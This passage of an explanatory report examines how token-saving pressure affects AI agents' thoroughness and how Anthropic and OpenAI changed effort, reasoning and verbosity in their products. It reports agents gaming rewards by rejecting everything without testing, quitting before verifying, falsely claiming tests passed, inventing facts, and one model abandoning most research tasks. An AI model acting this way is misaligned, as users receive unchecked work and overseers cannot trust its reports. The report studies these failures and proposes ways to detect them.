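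*AdaTIR* (2026) is more critical of OTC and cites a 14.2% drop in accuracy in one case. Its own penalty, which depends on the problem's difficulty, cut calls by 44.4% and raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by 6.6 points. The comparison with OTC is uneven because the OTC results used a limit of three calls per problem, while AdaTIR's used a limit of one.

### Whether agents still check their work

These call counts do not separate useful checks from waste. Ye and colleagues classify a second check of a confirmed result as a call that adds nothing. That is reasonable once the check has agreed with the first result, but the agent can't know beforehand that it will. If a check catches an error once in 20 times, the other 19 checks look like waste afterward, but a reward that trains the agent to skip all of them also trains it to skip the one that catches the error.

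Agents can also learn to stop running tests even when the reward doesn't penalize them for testing. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes a model that was trained to judge whether computer programs were correct and could use tools to test them. In one run, the reward depended only on whether the model's verdict was right. The average number of tool calls fell from 4.9 to below one, while accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%. This was probably because 85% of the training programs were faulty, so the model could get a high reward by rejecting everything. The full reward gives most of the credit for a rejection only if the model supplies an input that breaks the program.

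Poolside found a similar problem in its coding agents and responded by penalizing runs with too few steps. An agent that stops before a minimum number of tool calls scores −0.1, which is worse than the zero it would get for reaching the step limit. Poolside tuned the minimum to suppress runs that "give up" before verifying their solution. The penalty applies before the software tests the code, so an agent that stops too soon loses points even if its code works. An agent could still reach the minimum by making pointless calls, so the minimum works only together with the tests. Poolside was willing to pay for longer runs to get more reliable work, so the cost of tokens does not always lead developers to train agents to take fewer steps.

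### Coding agents that finish sooner

An agent may take fewer steps because it makes fewer mistakes. The experiment by Mehta and colleagues best supports this explanation, because their reward did not penalize steps. They work for Surge AI, which built the 1,700 tasks they used to train Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code. On tasks that changed existing software, the reward was the share of hidden tests for the requested features that the agent's code passed, or zero if the code broke anything that had worked before. For example, an agent received 0.25 points for passing 3 of 12 hidden tests, but none for passing all 12 if it broke an existing feature.

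| Test | Success before | Success after | Median steps before | Median steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 26.5% | 43.4% | 150 | 98 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 102 | 78 |

Mehta and colleagues compared runs on the same tasks and found that the trained model tested its work more carefully than the original. One task listed 20 requirements. The original model built nearly the whole feature but put two functions in the wrong place, so it failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model passed them all. Another task was to write a program that unpacks compressed files, with no compressed files to test it on. The trained model wrote a program to compress files, then checked that the two programs together recovered the original data.

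The researchers chose mainly tasks that only the trained model solved, where careful checking is most likely to show up. They did not report how often the model checked its work across all runs. The step counts also include failed attempts, so part of the reduction may come from the agent getting stuck less often. Even so, the experiment shows that training can make an agent faster and more thorough without rewarding it for speed.

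GPT-6 Astra reportedly set a record on DeepSWE with fewer steps, which fits the same explanation. DeepSWE asks agents to add features to existing software, and its reference solutions average 668 new lines of code, so an agent that skipped much of the work would be unlikely to reach Astra's score of 74%. The claim comes from Serena Ge of Datacurve, the company that created the test, and OpenAI published it without step counts in a post for businesses the week after Astra's launch. OpenAI also trained Astra to use fewer tokens, so greater skill and pressure to be brief could both have contributed. On software engineering in general, Astra scored slightly below Claude Fable 5.1. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 164 for Astra and 167 for Fable on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from several such tests.

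An agent can take fewer steps and still cost more to run. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a second model chose among five possible actions at every step of a coding task. The agent needed 35.9 steps instead of 46.4 and solved about as many tasks, but the total cost was 2.32 times as high because the extra actions had to be proposed and judged. *SWE-Shepherd* (2026) used a similar method on 100 tasks. Steps fell from 15.2 to 12.2, but the average cost rose from 2.9 to 5.3 cents and the success rate fell from 57% to 51%.

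### Unfinished work and the effort setting

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* lists ways in which the company's latest model behaves differently from earlier ones, including that it sometimes ends its turn before the work is done. The guide covers this problem separately from the choice of effort level, which suggests that Anthropic does not regard low effort as the only cause.

In a more serious case, Claude Mythos 5.2, Fable's counterpart with fewer restrictions, quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests, according to a news report on its system card (Kowalski, 2026, *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work*). The model might have objected to the research, judged the experiment pointless or tried to save effort, and the figure alone does not show which. Results at several effort levels would help to separate these explanations, since a model that was saving effort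 should quit less often at higher settings.

Anthropic's advice to users links effort more directly to skipped work. In *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, Hallie (2026), who works at Anthropic, explains that effort controls how many files Claude reads, how much it verifies and how far it continues before returning to the user. At low effort, Claude is more likely to ask the user for information than to use tokens to find it. Hallie recommends a higher effort level if Claude gets something wrong because it skipped a file, did not run the tests or abandoned a refactor partway through. If Claude had the relevant information and clearly tried but still failed, she recommends a more capable model.

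Hallie also says that Anthropic trained the model to behave appropriately at each effort level, so the model checks less at low effort partly because of training. Anthropic offers this as a choice between speed and thoroughness, and she says the advice applies mainly to users who have chosen a level below the default. The advice does not show that training made Claude less thorough at its default setting, or that Anthropic designed the levels to reduce its own costs. She says Anthropic watches for overthinking during training because it makes the model less effective, which would be a reason to shorten runs even if tokens were free.

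### Reliance on first attempts

Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and grades the results by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October 2026 with an average score of 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models in the November round, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the employee standard. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas and struggled to pick out the most important findings.

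A length penalty could teach a model to stop at its first attempt, since doing so saves tokens. But Hong compared finished models, which differ in much more than their length training. She also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests a different explanation. A model that overrates its first draft has no reason to write a second, even if tokens are free. Rewards that score only a final answer might also give models little practice in comparing drafts.

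### Telling competence from corner-cutting

Comparing agents' success on hidden requirements at equal step counts would help distinguish capable agents from careless ones. Suppose two agents each take about 60 steps on the same tasks and pass 95% of the tests they can see. If one passes 90% of the hidden tests and the other 70%, the second has probably built what the visible tests measure and neglected the rest. Partial results can look convincing. Before its extra training, Kimi K2.7 Code's median failed attempt on DeepSWE passed 86% of the tests for the new feature.

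Researchers can also plant errors that a normal check would reveal, such as a false search result that a second source contradicts. An agent that has dropped only redundant checks should catch these errors about as often as before, while one that has learned to avoid checking will miss more of them. This would directly test whether the second checks that Ye and colleagues class as waste have value.

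False claims of completion are easier to detect, because the software keeps a log of every command. If the agent reports that the tests passed, the log shows whether it ran them after its last change. Comparing the rate of false claims at each effort level would show whether a lower effort setting makes the agent less honest as well as less thorough. If an agent says it did not run the tests, the user has more work to do but knows what remains.

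*The Verification Horizon* (2026) scores efficiency and verification separately, each from 0 to 4. An agent that makes precise, economical tool calls gets a 4 for efficiency, but only a 1 for verification if it leaves the user to run checks it could have automated. A single combined score would hide that difference. Longer projects can also reveal poor checking. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), each new request builds on code the agent wrote for earlier ones, so an error it failed to catch can cause trouble later.

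To identify the cause of corner-cutting, researchers would have to apply these measures to versions of one model trained with and without a penalty for steps. Outsiders can do this only for open models. Ye and colleagues have released the weight changes from two of their trained models, so other researchers could plant errors in the same tasks and test whether those models catch fewer errors than the originals do.

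## Changes to effort and verbosity in deployed products

Companies can also change how much a finished model reasons and writes through default settings, system prompts and routing. These changes reach far more people than any experiment, and companies sometimes respond to complaints by explaining what they did and why. Anthropic gave the fullest such explanation after making three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026. It had reversed or fixed all three by April 20.

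### Claude Code's default effort

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Claude Code ran it at high effort. Some users complained that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that in internal tests, medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. It also used fewer tokens, so users' allowances lasted longer. On March 4, Anthropic made medium the default and announced this in a dialog box.

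Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and a more visible effort selector, but most users stayed on medium. On April 7, Anthropic changed the default back to high, and it later set an even higher one for Opus 4.7. It now calls the March change to medium "the wrong tradeoff".

Anthropic's tests had detected a loss of quality in this case, but the company underestimated how much users would mind. Some users also missed the dialog box. One programmer wrote in a reply to Anthropic on the forum Hacker News that they had not known about the new default until the output got much worse, and that they had lost about a day of work.

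### Deleted reasoning

On March 26, Anthropic tried to make it cheaper to resume an idle Claude Code session. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, and prompt caching makes the conversation cheap to re-read. After a period without use, the cache expires and the provider has to process the whole history again. In an extreme case, a user returns after an hour to a session of 900,000 tokens. At GPT-6 Astra's launch prices, re-reading those tokens from the cache would cost $0.90, while processing and storing them again would cost $11.25.

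Anthropic planned to delete the old reasoning only once, when a user came back after more than an hour. Deleting text usually stops the prompt from matching the cache, which is why it raised costs in the experiments by Yang and colleagues. In this case the cache had already expired, so the deletion should have saved tokens without that added cost.

A bug made Claude Code repeat the deletion on every later turn. Claude kept working but had less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits, and users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Each deletion also meant that the text no longer matched what had just been cached. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their limits unusually fast. The change was meant to save tokens but probably used more.

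The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and employees' own use of the product because it appeared only in sessions that had gone idle. An unrelated internal experiment and a change to how Claude Code displays reasoning made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, and fixed it on April 10. Idle sessions were routine for some users, though Anthropic describes them as a corner case. Willison (2026) reports in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that he had 11 of them open, and estimates that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones.

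### A limit of 25 words

The third change accompanied the release of Opus 4.7 on April 16. Anthropic says this model tends to be verbose, which makes it smarter on hard problems but uses more output tokens. Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in the final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality.

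While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to measure each one's effect on a broader set of evaluations. On one evaluation, the instruction lowered scores by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew it on April 20, after four days.

A drop of that size is easy to miss. Suppose a model solves 70% of tasks, and a developer tests it on 500 tasks with the instruction and 500 without. The difference between the two results has a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points, so a 3-point loss would look like noise. The developer would need about 1,900 tasks in each test for the loss to be twice the standard error. A developer who runs many evaluations may also see a drop in one of them by chance, but that is less likely here because both models showed the drop.

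Anthropic says the instruction hurt performance in combination with other prompt changes, so the 3% figure does not isolate the effect of brevity. Anthropic also does not explain why shorter notes made the model worse at coding. The model may use the text between tool calls to plan its next step, in which case the word limit removed some useful reasoning along with unnecessary text.

None of the three changes altered a trained model, and Anthropic says its API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude, was unaffected. The episode is therefore evidence of what happens when a company runs the same model with less reasoning, less memory of its reasoning or less text, but not of what happens when training makes a model briefer.

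### Users' own measurements

The most detailed outside evidence comes from Stella Laurenzo, who directs an AI group at the chipmaker AMD. In early April she published an audit of 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls from her team's logs. According to Claw Times, Claude had gone from reading code 6.6 times before an edit to just twice. It also rewrote whole files more often instead of making small edits. The team used an automatic check for behavior such as stopping early or avoiding responsibility for a problem. The check caught nothing before March 8, then an average of ten cases a day through the end of the month.

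The audit also concluded that Claude's reasoning had shortened by about 67% by late February, and linked this to a change that hid reasoning from users. gu-log's *17,871 Thinking Blocks Later* (2026) reports that the hidden share of reasoning blocks rose from 41.6% to 58.4% around March 8 and later reached 100%. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that the change affected only the display. He thought an analysis of the logs, which no longer contained the hidden text, could make missing text look like missing reasoning. The risk was real, because Claude Opus 4.6 had written the report from the logs, according to a statement quoted in the discussion thread *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*.

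Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* accepts Cherny's explanation of the hidden text but considers the loss of quality real. The drop in file reads is the best evidence of that loss, because the logs record tool calls whether or not they show the reasoning. The count of bad behavior is weaker evidence, because a newly installed check would also make the count jump from exactly zero.

Even the file reads come from a single team, which ran more than 50 agent sessions at once, according to ai-suka (2026). Laurenzo described the work as very consistent, but her team did not repeat the same tasks under the old and new settings, so a change in the work could explain part of the drop.

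The dates also complicate Anthropic's account, because the March 4 change cannot have caused the drop in reasoning length if reasoning was already much shorter by late February. Cherny pointed to an earlier change, on February 9, when Opus 4.6 launched with "adaptive thinking" as its default, which lets the model decide how long to reason instead of giving it a fixed budget. Anthropic's later account does not list this change among the causes.

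Cherny read five transcripts from a user who had set effort to high and found a problem with adaptive thinking. Posting again as bcherny, he reported that Claude had not reasoned at all on the turns where it made up facts, such as the version number of a software interface, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Five transcripts from a dissatisfied user cannot show how common this was, but they connect skipped reasoning to false statements in real work. They also suggest that the trained model was partly at fault. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude judges how complex each request is and may answer without reasoning, so a misjudgment can lead it to skip reasoning it needs, even at high effort.

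### Speed or cost

Anthropic says it wanted to reduce waiting times and help users stay within their limits. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a commenter who suspected that the company wanted to cut the cost of idle sessions and that latency was "a convenient excuse". These motives are hard to separate. Anthropic says in one place that it deleted old reasoning to reduce latency, and in another that it did so to reduce users' costs. When each task takes fewer tokens, a subscriber's allowance lasts longer and Anthropic has less to compute.

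Anthropic was short of computing capacity at the time, and told Fortune (2026) that compute was "a constraint across the entire industry". Fortune also reports that the company tested a change to its plans on about 2% of new sign-ups, and that its head of growth said usage had "changed fundamentally" since the plans were designed.

Cherny called medium effort a "sweet spot" that balanced intelligence against latency and cost. He also said Anthropic would test high effort as the default for Teams and Enterprise customers. His stated reason was that they would benefit from longer reasoning, but the change would also fit the billing incentives described earlier, because Anthropic had reportedly begun to charge enterprise customers by usage.

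Anthropic's reversals suggest that cost did not outweigh everything else. Restoring high effort made the average request more expensive to serve, and on April 23 the company also reset every subscriber's usage limits. If it had been trying to save money, the complaints evidently persuaded it that the savings were not worth the damage.

### OpenAI's automatic routing

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router, a program that decides which model answers a message, to choose between short and long reasoning. The router sent most questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, its choice was based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools and any explicit request to think hard. Users who reached their usage limits got smaller versions of the models.

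Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that some users felt ChatGPT now sent all their questions to cheaper, less capable models. On August 12, OpenAI let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", and brought back the older GPT-4o for all paying users.

An outside analysis quoted in Where's Your Ed At's *How Does GPT-5 Work?* describes GPT-5's router as a way to serve users at lower cost. Whether it saves money depends on what users would choose without it. Suppose a fast answer costs 0.1 cents, a reasoned one costs 2 cents, and the router sends 10% of questions to the reasoning model. The average answer then costs 0.29 cents, which is 86% less than if users always chose reasoning but nearly three times as much as if they never did.

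That may explain why OpenAI later removed the router for free users and subscribers to the low-cost Go plan. From December 11, 2025, they got the fast GPT-5.2 Instant model unless they selected reasoning themselves. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) say the purpose was "to maximize choice". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* argues that OpenAI was counting on many people never changing the default. OpenAI has not confirmed this motive, but its stated reason is weak, because it could have kept automatic routing as one of the choices, as it did for paying users. They could still turn on automatic switching in the settings after a redesign in March 2026.

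Another explanation, according to The Decoder, is that most users don't want to wait several minutes for an answer. OpenAI had already added an "Answer now" button that cuts the model's reasoning short.

In August 2026, OpenAI made the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna the default for free users, with unlimited text chats and a "Think" button for harder questions. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* describes the change as giving free users more chats with a weaker model.

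### Cuts to thinking time

OpenAI has also shortened the reasoning of models that users selected themselves. The table lists the changes it has documented.

| Date | Change in ChatGPT | OpenAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| September 17, 2025 | "Standard" becomes the default for GPT-5 Thinking, replacing the longer "Extended" on the Plus plan | Some users found answers slow |
| January 10, 2026 | Less thinking time at Standard and Light, and at Extended by mistake | Users prefer faster responses |
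| February 3, 2026 | Another small reduction at Standard | Testing |
| February 4, 2026 | Extended returns to its earlier level | Correction of the January mistake |

The accidental cut lasted 25 days and affected the people most likely to need long reasoning, since they had selected Extended themselves. OpenAI corrected it but left the deliberate cuts in place. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe those cuts as part of ongoing experiments to balance answer quality and speed, but do not give their size or their effect on accuracy.

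None of these explanations mentions serving cost, though shorter reasoning would have reduced that too.

### Customers who ask for fewer words

Some customers want shorter answers because they pay for output. In April 2026, the programmer Julius Brussee released "caveman", a tool that makes Claude Code answer in clipped, ungrammatical phrases. Hackaday's *So Expensive, a Caveman Can Do It* (2026) describes it as a way to cut costs. According to 404 Media's *Companies Are Making Claude and Codex Talk Like Cavemen*, Brussee says the tool's users include developers at OpenAI, Nvidia and GitHub, and a senior OpenAI employee contributed the code that makes it work with Codex.

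Brandur reproduces the tool's example. The ordinary reply takes 36 words to offer help, suggest that the program probably doesn't check properly whether a login token has expired, and promise a fix. The caveman version, which begins "Bug in auth middleware," takes about a dozen words but is more informative, because it names the faulty comparison in the code. The second reply seems to come from a model that has already found the bug, so the example exaggerates how much style alone can achieve.

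The tool's clipped style probably yields only modest savings on a coding agent. In the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, all output made up 11.2% of the cost. Halving it would save 5.6%, plus whatever the agent saves by re-reading a shorter history, but the style affects only the visible part of the output. Savings could be larger in ordinary chat, where replies make up more of the bill. Anthropic's experience with the 25-word limit suggests that a stricter style could make an agent less accurate, and a customer who has to repeat failed tasks might save nothing.

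Customers had strong reasons to try it anyway. 404 Media's *The Tokenpocalypse Is Here* reports that providers such as GitHub had begun charging by the token instead of a flat fee, and that Uber had capped employees' use of AI tools after urging them to use AI as much as possible. Another 404 Media article, *Companies Are Throttling Employees' AI Use Because It's Too Expensive*, reports that one company's AI spending tripled to more than $15 million a month. A developer that trains a model to use fewer tokens may therefore be responding to its customers' costs as well as its own.

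### Updated models with shorter replies

Some of OpenAI's product updates changed the model itself. In June 2025, the company released a new version of o4-mini meant to improve response length, but withdrew it within a week because automatic monitoring detected more content flags. OpenAI did not say whether responses were supposed to get shorter or longer, or what content was flagged. Still, the case shows that adjusting length in a deployed model can come with an unexpected change in other behavior, as it did in the experiments on refusals.

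OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an August 2026 update that makes answers more direct and leaves out unnecessary detail. OpenAI also reports that responses to financial, medical and legal questions were 68% less likely to contain a factual error than those from GPT-5.5 Instant.

That measure favors short answers. If each factual claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, a response with 20 claims has a 33% chance of containing an error, and one with 8 claims has a 15% chance. Cutting the number of claims from 20 to 8 would make faulty responses 55% less common even if each claim were no more reliable. OpenAI says the new model also uses its sources better, and the 68% figure doesn't show how much each change contributed. A user benefits from the shorter answer if it omits only unimportant claims, but not if it omits a warning about a drug.

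The update applies only to ordinary chats. OpenAI kept a different version of GPT-5.6 Sol for Codex and for Work, the part of ChatGPT that carries out longer tasks. So a company can adapt one model to several products, instead of training it once and varying only the effort setting.

### From users' behavior to training

The best-documented case of product data entering training concerns the GPT-5 router. OpenAI says it trained the router continuously on when users switched models, which responses they preferred and how often answers were correct. This changed which model answered a question, but the statement does not say that the same data trained the models themselves. Cost is not among the signals OpenAI names, although developers can easily include it. *Agentic Routing* (2026) describes a router for agents that its developers retrain on records of earlier runs to minimize

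ℓ + λC

where ℓ measures how badly a run went, C is its cost and λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose ℓ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. A cheap model fails 20% of the time at 5 cents per run, and an expensive one fails 10% of the time at 40 cents. If λ is 0.5 per dollar, the cheap model scores 0.225 and the expensive one 0.30, so the router learns to choose the cheap one. If λ is 0.1, the scores are 0.205 and 0.14, and it learns to choose the expensive one.

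The public record is less specific about the language models themselves. OpenAI describes the August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol as "tuned for how you use ChatGPT", which suggests that usage guided the update but leaves open whether users' conversations or choices served as training data. At Anthropic, Cherny said he was investigating the turns without reasoning "with the model team". His statement shows that user complaints can reach the people who develop the models, but not that training changed as a result.

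Anthropic confirms that it trains for brevity. In its account of the Claude Code problems, it says it "ultimately" used model training, prompting and better display of reasoning to reduce verbosity. It does not describe the training or say whether the training shortened the hidden reasoning as well as the visible text. The only drawback of verbosity it mentions is the extra output tokens, which cost both Anthropic and its customers money.

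If a developer trains a model on users' choices, the model could learn to skip checks even without a reward for saving tokens. Suppose users compare a quick answer with a slow one and pick the quick one 60% of the time when both look right. Suppose also that on 25% of questions, only the quick answer contains an error, and that users reject it whenever they notice. If they notice every error, the quick answer wins 45% of comparisons, so training favors the slow one. If they notice only one error in five, the quick answer wins 57%, so training favors the quick one. No developer has reported this effect in a deployed model. A separate measure of correctness, like the one OpenAI used for its router, would counteract the effect for the kinds of errors it can detect.
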